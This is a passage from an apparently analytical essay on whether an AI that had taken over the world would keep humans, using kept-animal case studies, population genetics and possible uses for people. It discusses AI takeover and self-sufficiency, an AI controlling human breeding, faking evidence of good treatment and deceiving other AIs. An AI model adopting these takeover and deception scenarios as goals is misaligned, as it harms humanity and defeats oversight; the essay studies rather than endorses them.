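No more than 50 southern white rhinos survived in South Africa in the late 1800s, all in one reserve. By 2012 there were 19,030. The Scientific Authority of South Africa's *Non-detriment finding for Ceratotherium simum simum (southern white Rhinoceros)* (2024) attributes much of this growth to making rhinos worth owning. Conservation staff learned to move them safely in the 1960s, trophy hunting began in 1968, and from the late 1980s the authorities auctioned live animals to landowners. Landowners earned money from tourists, hunters and the sale of surplus rhinos. Hunters shot very few, recently about 68 a year.

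Poaching then rose sharply to supply buyers in Asia, who use the horn in traditional medicine and ornaments. Poachers killed 13 white rhinos in South Africa in 2007 and 1,151 in 2014. The state-owned Kruger National Park lost about three-quarters of its white rhinos between 2010 and 2020. Numbers on private land kept rising, and the private and communal share of the national herd grew from 25% in 2010 to 61% in 2023. The country had at least 12,531 white rhinos at the end of 2025, according to *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026).

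Private owners spent about 2 billion rand on managing and protecting rhinos between 2009 and 2017, or very roughly $20 million a year. Trophy hunts brought in only about $3 million a year between 2017 and 2022. Security costs rose about fivefold from 2012 to 2018, while the average price of a live rhino fell from 365,000 rand in 2009 to 150,000 in 2023. Around half of the 300 or so properties that had rhinos gave them up. In 2018, 28% of private owners were disinvesting, 57% were carrying on as before and 15% were investing in more, according to The Conversation's *Half of Africa's white rhino population is in private hands*. Daily Maverick reports that owners whose security costs had gone up were selling, and that few people wanted to buy.

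Private ownership therefore became more concentrated instead of disappearing. The largest investor, John Hume, built up a herd of 2,000 rhinos, hoping that governments would legalize the trade in horn, which grows back after an owner trims it. They did not, and he received no bids when he put the whole herd up for auction in 2023.

Hume's ranch shows how much an animal's life depends on what it is used for. The ranch held nearly 2,000 rhinos on about 8,200 hectares, or about four hectares each. Other private and communal land with rhinos averaged about 270 hectares per rhino. That land also supports other wildlife, which explains part of the difference. But the use matters too, because tourists and hunters pay for an animal in a landscape, whereas horn buyers don't care where it lived. Conditions on the ranch were still better than on a battery farm. The rhinos could choose their mates and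 mostly behaved normally, and the herd grew by about 9% a year.

The conservation charity African Parks bought Hume's herd at a steep discount later in 2023. National Geographic's *What Does It Take to Move 2,000 Rhinos?* (2026) describes how the charity is now moving the animals to reserves across Africa, about a dozen at a time, a process that will take a decade. An owner who cared only about income would have had little reason to take on 2,000 unprofitable rhinos.

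Horn exports may yet change the economics of keeping rhinos. In July 2026 a South African court refused the government leave to appeal against an order to issue export permits for about 500 horns, as Stoddard (2026) reports in *High court dismisses appeal against rhino horn exports, reigniting hot-button issue*. Owners hope that horn sales will pay for protection. If they do, there could be many more rhinos, but I would not assume they would live like the ones tourists come to see.

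The southern white rhino is only a partial counterexample to Beyman. Its usefulness helped to turn 50 animals into many thousands, but nearly all of them live behind fences. The median group in Africa has seven members and 46 square kilometres to live in, according to *African and Asian Rhinoceroses* (Ferreira, Baruch-Mordo and colleagues, 2025).

### Cattle and chickens

About 1.5 billion cattle are alive today, all descended from the aurochs, according to Strange Animals' *Aurochs* (2025). Cattle became one of the most numerous large mammals on Earth as farmland took over the wild aurochs' habitat. The wild aurochs died out even though a king protected them. This fits Simpson's point about tagua palms that demand for a bulk product multiplies whatever supplies it and displaces the rest.

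Chickens are even more numerous, with more than 20 billion alive at any time. Shoppers pay for them when they buy meat and eggs, and farmers save money by keeping them close together. Birds raised for meat generally live in crowded sheds, and many laying hens live in cages. Cattle often have more space, at least for part of their lives, because grass is spread out and letting them walk to it is cheaper than bringing it to them.

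People still use livestock because nobody has yet found a cheaper way to get most of what these animals provide. American farm horses were in the same position in 1910. They too supplied something in bulk, and there were tens of millions of them because each additional horse did more work. Livestock may therefore be at an earlier stage of the same pattern. If a factory could make eggs for less than a hen can, the number of hens would probably fall, as the number of mules did.

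### Why the outcomes differed

| Animal | Main use | Who paid | Lowest number | Latest number | How it lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurochs | Royal hunting | Polish Crown | 0 (1627) | 0 | In one protected forest, until 1627 |
| European bison | Royal hunting | Kings and tsars | 13 founders of today's herds | About 5,000 free (2017) | Mostly in forests, some with winter feeding |
| Père David's deer | Imperial hunting | Emperors, then a duke | 18 (about 1900) | Over 14,000 in China | In reserves, with some outside |
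| US horses and mules | Farm work | Farmers | About 3 million (1960) | Perhaps 10 million horses | On farms and in stables |
| Vicuña | Wool | Wool buyers and villages | About 10,000 (1960s) | About 500,000 | On open hills, with some on ranches |
| White rhino, South Africa | Tourism, hunting, live sales | Landowners and the state | Under 50 (late 1800s) | At least 12,531 (2025) | In fenced reserves and ranches |
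| Cattle | Meat and milk | Shoppers | No collapse | About 1.5 billion | From open range to feedlots |
| Chickens | Meat and eggs | Shoppers | No collapse | Over 20 billion | Mostly in sheds and cages |

The number of animals kept, and the space they had, depended largely on what they were used for. Royal hunts and zoo displays needed only a few animals. Eggs, beef and ploughing required enormous numbers, and keepers gave each animal as little space as they could. Animals that had to live more or less wild to be useful, as in safari tourism, had more room, and their number depended on how much land their keepers could spare.

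Hunters nearly exterminated the vicuña for its wool. The wool stayed the same, but the species recovered because control over the animals changed. Poachers did similar damage to rhinos because they valued the horn but had no stake in next year's horn. An AI that had taken over the world would not have this problem, because nobody could poach its people. The most relevant cases are therefore animals whose keepers had secure possession of them, such as farm horses, livestock and, to a lesser extent, privately owned rhinos.

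In those cases the keeper's alternatives mattered most. An alternative can be another source of what the animal provides, such as the tractor, or another use for the land and feed. The vicuña has been fairly safe from both, because buyers of luxury fabric want real vicuña and few activities pay well at the high altitudes where it lives. People would be much less safe, because a superintelligence could invent substitutes faster than farmers could and might find a use for almost any land.

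Few of the keepers had purely practical motives. The Polish kings wanted to save the aurochs for posterity as well as hunt it, and National Geographic calls the owner of the 2,000 rhinos "a rhino-mad millionaire". Laws also restrained people who would otherwise have killed the animals. To guess what an AI with no such feelings or laws would do, we have to consider what would have happened to the animals without them. The bison and the milu would have died out by 1927, horses would have declined much as mules did, and nobody would have rescued Hume's herd. Vicuñas might have survived in some places, but probably in smaller numbers.

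This is worse for people than Beyman's argument in one way and better in another. When animals were kept only for their use, there were usually either vast numbers of them or hardly any, as predicted by the proportional model, in which every individual is worth keeping until none is. Populations of a few thousand were generally kept for prestige or affection, or protected by law. The record therefore gives some support to the idea that usefulness would not protect billions of people for long, but less to the idea that it would reliably protect a few thousand.

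### How far the cases can be trusted

These animals are a biased sample. The aurochs, bison and milu are famous because they died out or nearly did, and the vicuña and southern white rhino because they recovered. Animals that people have kept in steady, moderate numbers for centuries, such as reindeer and camels, rarely come up in arguments about usefulness.

The answer can easily depend on which animals are examined, as the white rhino shows. Only two northern white rhinos are left, both females that cannot breed, although their horn is as valuable as that of the southern subspecies. Someone who looked only at the southern animals might conclude that usefulness saves rhinos, but the northern ones suggest that it kills them. A list of kept animals also leaves out the many species that were useful to hunters and died out before anyone had a reason to keep them.

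How common remnants look also depends on whether one counts species or individuals. Three of the eight rows in the table are royal remnants, but nearly all the individual animals are livestock. Counting individuals seems better for estimating how many people would survive. But farmers bred today's billions of chickens from a much smaller population because they were useful. People now alive are more like the horses of 1920, in that they already exist and an AI would be deciding whether to go on supporting them.

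A better test would take every species that people kept for use in some past year, such as 1800, and track what happened to each one. Draught animals would be a good place to start, because engines have taken over most of their work in rich countries and the owners of oxen, donkeys, mules and horses faced much the same choice. If affection saved the horse, the animals that people were less fond of should have declined further.

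## How few people could form a lasting population?

Beyman's figure of a few thousand is a guess. It could be much too high, since the rescued herds of milu and European bison recovered from 18 and 13 animals. But herds that small can also die out, and the ones that did are mostly forgotten. Conservation biologists have been trying since about 1980 to work out how many individuals are enough, and a few researchers have asked the same about people on starships and other planets.

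### Bad luck and lost variation

Chance matters more in a small group. If a group has only ten children in a generation, there is a 1 in 512 chance that they will all be the same sex, which would end the group. Over 100 generations of that size, the risk is about 18%. With a hundred children in each generation, it is negligible. Epidemics and failed harvests can strike a population of any size, but a large one is more likely to have enough survivors to rebuild.

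Small populations also lose genetic variation. People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and pass on only one to each child. In a small group, some variants may by chance not be passed to any child, and they are then lost unless outsiders bring them back or a mutation recreates them. Everyone in the group also becomes more closely related. A child of related parents is more likely to inherit the same harmful variant from both, and biologists call the resulting loss of health and fertility inbreeding depression.

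Geneticists measure variation by heterozygosity, *H*, the chance that an individual's two copies of a gene differ. Suppose that *N*ₑ individuals mate at random. They have 2*N*ₑ copies of the gene between them, so two copies picked at random from their offspring have a 1/(2*N*ₑ) chance of coming from the same parental copy. The population loses that fraction of its variation in each generation, and after *t* generations the share remaining is

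*H*ₜ/*H*₀ = (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*.

If *N*ₑ is 50, about 37% of the variation remains after 100 generations, or 2,500 to 3,000 years for people. If it is 500, about 90% remains. Even a population with an *N*ₑ of 50 loses only about 5% in the first five generations. The formula leaves out mutation, which adds variation, and natural selection, which can remove or preserve it.

The effective population size, *N*ₑ, is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. It is usually much smaller than the headcount because some individuals have many offspring and others none, and population size fluctuates. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, put the average ratio of effective size to headcount at 0.1 to 0.2 for wild species, so an effective size of 500 requires 2,500 to 5,000 animals.

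Biologists disagree about which threat is more urgent. Russell Lande argued in *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* (1988) that births and deaths usually matter sooner than genetics in wild populations. Frankham and colleagues cite later evidence that most species survive long enough for genetic problems to contribute to their extinction.

### The search for a general number

In 1981 Mark Shaffer defined the minimum viable population as the smallest isolated one with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, despite chance events, genetic problems and natural catastrophes. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, point out that he chose these criteria "tentatively and arbitrarily". Later researchers mostly accepted a much lower standard, a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years. Biology can't determine how much risk is acceptable, so any minimum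 depends partly on what the AI wants.

Ian Franklin had proposed a simpler guide in 1980, the 50/500 rule. An effective size of 50 would prevent serious inbreeding depression in the short term, and 500 would preserve the ability to evolve indefinitely. The 50 came mostly from animal breeders' opinions, while the 500 was an estimate of the size at which mutation adds genetic variation as fast as chance removes it.

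Frankham and colleagues argue that both numbers should at least double. They predict that wild animals with an effective size of 50 would lose about 26% of their fitness (their success at surviving and reproducing) in five generations. This matches a formula in which inbreeding multiplies fitness by *e*^(−6*F*), where *F* is the share of heterozygosity lost, here about 5%. Keeping the loss of fitness to 10% would take an effective size of 142. They settle on at least 100, because the data are limited and natural selection may remove some of the harmful variants. They also raise the second number from 500 to 1,000, because Franklin's calculation concerned traits with little effect on survival, and variation that does affect survival takes a larger population to maintain. At their usual ratio of effective to actual size, 1,000 means 5,000 to 10,000 individuals.

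These revisions probably matter less for people in a reserve than for wild animals. Inbreeding does more harm in harsh conditions, which is one reason Frankham and colleagues distrust a number that came from farms and laboratories. But an enclosure with plenty of food and good medicine would be more like a farm than the wild. A population whose keeper controls its surroundings also has less need to evolve.

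*Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected published estimates for 212 species. The original studies used different periods and levels of risk, so the paper adjusted them all to a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, which for people would be 1,000 years or a little more. The median was 4,169 individuals, and for mammals it was 3,876. That is about what Beyman guessed for sloths and people.

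In a later review, Traill and colleagues recommended at least 5,000 adults as a general target. Flather and colleagues replied that no single number fits all species. They reanalysed estimates for 102 vertebrates from an earlier study and found that the ranges of uncertainty ran from 425 to 54,712. For 61 of the species, the range did not include 5,000. The statistical model that Traill and colleagues had used to make the estimates comparable explained only 6.3% of the variation among them, and much of the rest presumably reflects real differences between species and places. Traill and colleagues had themselves written in 2007 that the minimum population depends on context.

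Flather and colleagues seem right, and their objection is even stronger for people in an AI's care. Wild animals need large numbers partly to survive droughts, diseases and bad winters. A superintelligence could prevent most of these, so the median for wild mammals is more likely to be too high for its purposes than too low.

### Estimates for people

The anthropologist John Moore calculated that a starship crew of 150 to 180 could maintain its numbers for six to eight generations. Everyone would have at least ten possible spouses within three years of their age, according to the University of Florida's *Distant space travel better conducted as family affair* (2002). The crew would start as young, childless couples.

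Cameron Smith, also an anthropologist, got a far larger figure. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), Smith gives a range of 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only 150 years and recommends 40,000, with an effective population size of 23,400. A crew of that size should stay in good health even after a severe catastrophe. In Space.com's *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*, Smith contrasts that aim with taking just enough people to "squeak by".

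Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, simulated both crews person by person for 200 years, including one disaster that killed 30% of each crew. Moore's crew of 150 shrank to about 56, of whom a fifth were inbred. A crew of 14,000, the low end of Smith's range, shrank to 6,171, with almost no inbreeding. Both crews shrank because of the simulation's birth limit rather than their size. Each woman was allowed about two children, and some had fewer, so births never made up for deaths. In a longer run, even the crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

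Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year space voyage and found that the smallest starting crew whose population survived in all of 100 runs was 98 people, half of them women and none of them related. Crews of 50 survived about half the time, and crews of 68 or more nearly always did. The simulation let the crew have more children whenever the ship had room.

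The 98 people are only the founders, and their descendants soon number about 450, so the result doesn't show that a population could stay at 98 indefinitely. The simulation's rules also banned inbreeding, but no closed group can avoid it completely for long. A person in the seventh generation has 128 places for founders in their family tree, so with only 98 founders, some must appear more than once. The ban can therefore only have covered fairly close relatives. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they left out mutation, selection and the random loss of variants. If the effective size were 200, for example, the formula above would leave about 65% of the original variation at the end of the voyage.

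In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) estimated the minimum from working hours instead of genetics. Suppose a task takes a lone settler *r* hours a year. If *n* settlers share the equipment, the time each must spend on it falls to *r*/*n*^*α*, where *α* is larger for things that are easier to share, such as a water system. The settlement survives if all tasks together take less than 31.25% of each person's time, the share Salotti estimates is available for work. On Mars, without help from Earth, that requires at least 110 people.

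*Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* (2024) describes a simulation in which a Mars colony needed only 22 settlers, but the colony only had to stay at ten or more people for 28 years.

| Estimate | Starting number | Has to last | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 150–180 | 6–8 generations | Choice of spouses |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | 5 generations | Good health after a catastrophe |
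| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Avoiding close inbreeding |
| Salotti | 110 | Indefinitely | Hours of work |

The estimates run from about a hundred to tens of thousands mainly because they address different questions. Smith's number is large because it includes a wide safety margin, not because the voyage is long. That margin makes sense for a ship that nobody can help, but an AI could replenish one group from another or prevent the catastrophe. Salotti's limit would disappear if machines supplied the food and air.

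### How a keeper could need fewer people

An AI that controlled who had children could preserve genetic variation with fewer people than a free population would need. If *N* adults have families that vary in size with variance *V*, the effective size is roughly 4*N*/(*V* + 2). When family size is left to chance, *V* is about 2 and the effective size is about *N*. If every adult has exactly two children, *V* is zero and the effective size doubles. Franklin's effective size of 500 would then require only 250 parents in each generation, or perhaps 700 people including children and the old.

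Choosing the couples also reduces the number of people needed. Marin and Beluffi cite work on laboratory animals in which careful pairing can maintain a colony of 25 pairs almost indefinitely, and rotating mates between groups can halve the number needed. They consider such rotation morally questionable for people, but that would not deter an AI that cared nothing for human welfare.

Freezing sperm, eggs or embryos would reduce the number further. Marin notes that even a tiny crew could carry enough of them to prevent inbreeding entirely, and that using stored sperm is fairly simple. Some samples might fail over time, but an AI could store plenty. Researchers have used an artificial womb to support very premature lambs. If an AI developed one that could carry a human embryo to birth, it could produce people from frozen embryos when it needed them and would not have to keep anyone alive until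 then.

With gene editing, the AI might not need a large stock of samples. It could repair harmful variants in an embryo, or restore lost variants from a record of their DNA sequences. Doing this for a whole population would take much better tools than doctors have now, but a superintelligence could probably make them.

An AI would therefore have very little biological reason to keep many people. Beyman's figure of a few thousand would be cautious for a wild species, but it seems like more than a capable keeper would need if it wanted only to prevent extinction.

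### Whether small populations lose skills

A child born from a frozen embryo would inherit human genes but would have to learn everything else. Some anthropologists think a population needs more people to preserve its skills than to preserve its genes, and their most famous example is Tasmania.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives an estimate of about 4,000 people living there when Europeans arrived. They had around 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made a wider range. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Warm clothing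 probably disappeared too, since people seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Fish bones also vanish from the archaeological record, though one archaeologist suspects they came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

Henrich explains these losses with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount *α*, but luck or experiment allows a few to do better than the expert. A second quantity, *β*, measures how much the results vary. With *N* learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

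−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

More learners mean more chances that somebody will surpass the expert, and the next generation can then copy that person. The average skill falls if the number of learners, *N*, is below *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). Henrich estimates that a typical skill in Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners, leaving out children and allowing for men and women doing different work. If *α*/*β* is 7, the threshold is about 600 and the skill survives, but if it is 8, the threshold is about 1,700 and the skill slowly decays. This would explain why Tasmanians went on improving their stone tools while they lost crafts that were harder to learn.

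Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave these things up because they were not worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in an even colder place on similar food, yet had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

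Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its fit to the evidence. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill if children copy only a parent, or if learners copy whatever is most common. Henrich had found that some learning from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, but this holds only if learners sometimes copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues accept that one study found people in Fiji preferred to copy successful people when learning to fish, grow yams and use medicinal plants, but they deny that people in all societies do this.

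They also doubt that a drop in skill leads people to abandon a technology. A village that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catches 90 may well keep its nets, and its members can practise more. The model also treats a complex tool as one that is hard to copy. Other researchers measure complexity by the number of parts or by how much the parts depend on one another, and these definitions can give different results.

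Tests of the population-size hypothesis, that larger populations sustain more complex culture, have had mixed results in real societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools among 40 farming and herding groups. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. It also quotes a finding that more than two-thirds of tests do not support the hypothesis. Population size may well matter in some conditions, but the evidence is too weak to support a minimum population for keeping a culture going.

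It is also unclear how far the Tasmanian case applies to a remnant kept by an AI. Tasmanians could learn only from people who were alive, while people in a reserve could have books, recordings and a tireless teacher if the AI provided them. Even then, 4,000 people could not fill as many specialised occupations as eight billion do, however well they learned. That would not matter to an AI that wanted only to preserve the species, but an AI that wanted something only skilled people could make would have to keep enough of them to continue making it.

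## For what purposes might an AI keep humans, and how many would each need?

If a few hundred people could keep the species going, an AI would need another reason to keep more. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) offers around 40 arguments for sparing humanity, hoping that an AI will read them early in its development. Turchin estimates that such a message would have about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. The open letter that Beyman answered draws on many of the same arguments, which suggest uses for humans ranging from sorting garbage to impressing aliens. Some of these uses don't require living people, and the rest differ greatly in how many people they require, how free those people would have to be, and how long the AI would need them.

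### Are people ever the best means to anything?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to all such lists that people are almost never the most efficient way to get something. Their example, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an AI that values symmetry. People have symmetrical bodies and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if its idea of symmetry were so odd that humans ranked highest, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer improved people, and store them with as few resources as possible. Its goal would give it no reason to preserve the particular people now living, or their freedom.

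This is a strong argument, but there are three answers to it. First, because of comparative advantage, a worker doesn't have to be the best at anything to be worth employing. Second, the better alternative may not exist yet. Third, some purposes concern the actual people now alive. An AI that wants to show others how it treated its creators cannot use a substitute for them, however good.

### Labour while AI still depends on people

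In late 2026, AI companies still need many people to build and run their machines. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data centre projects in the United States are driving up wages in the skilled trades and worsening a shortage of construction workers. The staffing company Kelly Services advises recruiting people from telecommunications and the electricity grid (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*).

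In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a test for when this dependence would end. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. With today's kind of hardware, robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten.

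*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about why their forecasts are so far apart. Lee gives AI self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks their control software limits them more than their bodies do, and expects the software to improve quickly. Lee replies that no robot hand is close to a human one, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not economical, however good its software. He also stresses the know-how that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train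 AI on this know-how because it would be profitable, and AI to work out the rest by trial and error.

Office work will probably be the first kind of work for which an AI no longer needs humans. In 2026 forecasters at AI Futures brought forward their estimates of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One moved their median estimate from late 2029 to mid 2028.

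Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a nearly self-sufficient AI would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough, doing unskilled work with cameras on their heads and taking the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee's first guess is tens of millions, though he is unsure of the exact scale. He thinks the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, so if the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there. In the same way, each new almond orchard needs its own bees.

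Lee also says that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could get by with unreliable robots and keep repairing or replacing them. So if the AI needed little enough labour for a remnant to supply, bad robots could supply it too. This suggests that the need for labour would protect millions of people for a while and then, fairly soon, almost nobody. Even tens of millions would be less than 1% of the people now alive, although the workers would presumably need families and people to support them.

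### Labour after machines can do everything

Economists often answer that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI has a fixed number of robots. In a day, a robot can make 100 circuit boards or mine 10 tonnes of zinc ore, and a person can make one circuit board or mine one tonne. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 circuit boards for each tonne it mines, while a person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person five boards for a tonne of ore, both gain.

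The wage in this example is high only because robots are scarce. Once the AI can build as many as it wants, it won't pay more for a tonne of ore than it costs to have another robot mine it. If building and running a robot takes 20 kilowatt-hours a day, or 2 for each tonne it mines, a person who mines one tonne a day can earn at most 2 kilowatt-hours. A day's food contains a little more energy than that, and growing it takes far more. People would still have a comparative advantage in mining, but their wage wouldn't buy enough food to live on. Supervision, delays and mistakes would lower the wage further.

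Comparative advantage doesn't protect people from having their land or labor seized either. The theory compares what two parties get by trading with what each would have alone, so it assumes that both can refuse to trade and keep what they own, which horses never could. An AI that could take people's land and order them to work might still give them the jobs at which they had a comparative advantage, but the theory doesn't imply that it would pay them.

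Thompson therefore asks when an AI that cares only about output would choose to trade instead of stealing. The model puts people in four situations, each worse than the last:

- Governments can still punish the AI. It trades if punishing theft would cost people less than the theft itself, because otherwise they would not carry out the threat.
- The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI. If it is patient, it takes only a moderate share, so that they stay.
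- People cannot leave. A patient AI again settles for a moderate share.
- The AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance.

In the last case, let *E* be what the AI gains from a purchase, *I* what it gains by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and *β* its discount factor, the measure of its patience. It pays in advance if

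*βE* ≥ *I*.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape and that is also impatient.

That result is encouraging only while people produce something the AI wants and cannot get more cheaply. Better robots raise *I*, and once *I* is larger than *E*, the purchase is not worthwhile however patient the AI is. The AI in the model then leaves people alone to live at subsistence. A real AI might take the land they live on, an option the model leaves out. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI to limit the damage it did them, but they would need something to pay with.

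Thompson also accepts that the same reasoning could lead to slavery. A patient AI that owned slaves would give them food, health care and education to the extent that these raised output, so the reasoning rules out pointless cruelty but not much else.

Turchin himself suggests only modest work for humans, such as sorting garbage. An AI might use people for this because their bodies heal and reproduce themselves and their brains use little energy, though Turchin admits that nanotechnology could surely do it more efficiently.

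### Backup maintenance

A. Nobody, an essayist who expects AI to wipe people out, thinks the only realistic way for some to survive is as emergency caretakers. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable computers and robots at the same time but leave people unharmed. People who depended on the AI for everything would have a strong reason to get it running again.

The essay argues that the AI would keep as few caretakers as possible, because each one uses resources and adds to the risk of sabotage. They would have little freedom, even over whether to have children. But the AI could not control them too tightly, because it would need them to improvise when it could not give them instructions.

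A. Nobody doesn't say how many caretakers this would take. A disaster might damage thousands of sites, but people would only have to restart one power station, one data centre and one robot factory, and the robots could do the rest. If the restart took 500 workers, and the AI kept three such crews in different places, it would need about 4,000 people, including children and the old. The 500 is only a guess, but this purpose best fits Beyman's picture of a few thousand people in an enclosure.

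This purpose might not justify keeping even that many people, because the AI could instead keep spare robots switched off in a shielded vault, or copies of itself in other star systems. The writer A. Nobody agrees that the AI could design machines to do the whole job, and that people would at best be an extra layer of protection.

### Information, study and later uses

Every person knows things that nobody else does, and Turchin argues that an AI should preserve this information because it could be almost impossible to reconstruct. Its value grows with the number of people, since the memories of the eight-billionth person are as new as those of the first. But the AI has to collect them only once. Turchin proposes uploading people and estimates that the information would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material, so an AI could preserve everyone's memories without keeping people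 alive.

Scientific study might need living people for longer. Turchin expects an AI to simulate the human past to estimate how often intelligent life arises and what alien AIs might be like, and points out that this would be harder if the AI had killed everyone early on. But it would need only a sample of people to measure human traits. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and a million is enough for a tenth of a point.

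Studying whole societies could take far more people. An experiment on how a civilisation of billions develops needs billions of people, and they would have to be free, because interference would spoil the result. This is probably the strongest reason for a scientific AI to keep humanity roughly as it is. However, the AI would already have extensive records of one such civilisation, and it might learn as much from a simulation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the possibility of an AI that stores records of people and occasionally runs digital copies of them in a controlled setting. It also argues that an AI interested in minds could build more fascinating ones to study.

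The open letter offers the AI a continuing supply of training data, the human writing and other records from which AI systems learn. Supplying it might require many people living fairly ordinary lives, but only as long as the AI could learn something from human data that it could not generate itself. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar objection to the idea that an AI would value varied human advice. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence could design minds that were much more varied than people and used less energy.

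An AI might also keep humans for their option value, in case it has a use for them later, and a few thousand people would usually be enough for that. The open letter adds that bringing humanity back might take more resources than sparing it. Turchin adds that killing people may be irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can still kill them later.

But Turchin also asks any AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or scanning them. If that worked, the AI could keep the option of using humans later without keeping anyone alive. Option value also tends to shrink with time, because an AI that had planned for thousands of years would probably have little left to learn about what people were good for.

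### Trade with aliens

Turchin suggests that an AI might keep some people to trade information about them with alien AIs, or to sell the people themselves to a benevolent one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of this the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI's probes meet an alien civilisation that buys a copy of the AI's records of Earth and runs the people in them, perhaps in a zoo.

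Records are easy to copy, so one set could supply any number of buyers. The AI would need living people only if a buyer cared whether the originals had survived, as in the deal Greenblatt describes. Such a buyer might pay for all eight billion people, and perhaps more if they were thriving. The AI would then have to look after them until the buyer turned up, which might take millions of years.

### Showing that it can be trusted

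An AI might also spare people as evidence of its character. In the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, expanding civilisations are rare, and their light has not had time to reach Earth. An AI that took this model seriously would expect to meet some of them eventually. They might decide whether to trust it partly by how it had treated the weaker beings that created it.

How much this matters to the AI depends partly on how it makes decisions. If it considers only the effects of its own actions, it will spare people only if it expects somebody to find out and respond. An AI that followed functional decision theory would choose as if it were choosing for every agent that reasons the same way. It might spare its creators because it would do better in a universe where AIs generally did so. An AI that followed evidential decision theory would choose whichever action would be the best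 news. That could mean sparing people, if doing so were a sign that it was the sort of AI that others cooperate with, or killing them, if that were a sign that it was the ruthless sort that wins.

The AI's audience might be running its world as a simulation. Turchin describes a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson. People would promise that if they ever built a friendly superintelligence, they would use it to simulate rogue AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI could then never be sure that it was not in one of these simulations. It might ignore the possibility as too remote, but Turchin replies that the chance is not remote, and is probably above 50% if the AI accepts Bostrom's simulation argument. The AI might also suspect that the simulators were looking for ruthlessness.

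An AI might keep humans to show observers it could later meet that it treated its creators well, and this purpose could support far more than a remnant. Such observers would want to know what happened to all the humans, and 4,000 survivors in an enclosure would be evidence that the AI killed eight billion. If the AI sees a 1% chance of meeting observers who would reward it for sparing everyone, it should do so as long as the reward is worth more than 100 times what it gives up by sparing them.

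The AI may also need to do more than keep humans alive. If that takes almost no resources, a ruthless AI would do it too, so observers would learn very little from it. Letting people flourish openly would take more resources and so might be more convincing.

The AI might be able to fake the evidence. It could kill everyone and invent a history of happy lives, or alter the survivors so that they always seemed content. If observers knew that such fakes were easy, they would give the AI no credit for actually keeping people happy, and it would have no reason to do so. But the AI could find it difficult to fool a civilisation more advanced than itself.

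Another problem is that AIs may have better ways to establish trust. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds, or oversee the building of a third AI that both trusted. But an AI that let another inspect its mind would expose its weaknesses, and a more capable AI might deceive it about its own mind in return. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, also points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one side could hide a back door in the jointly built AI.

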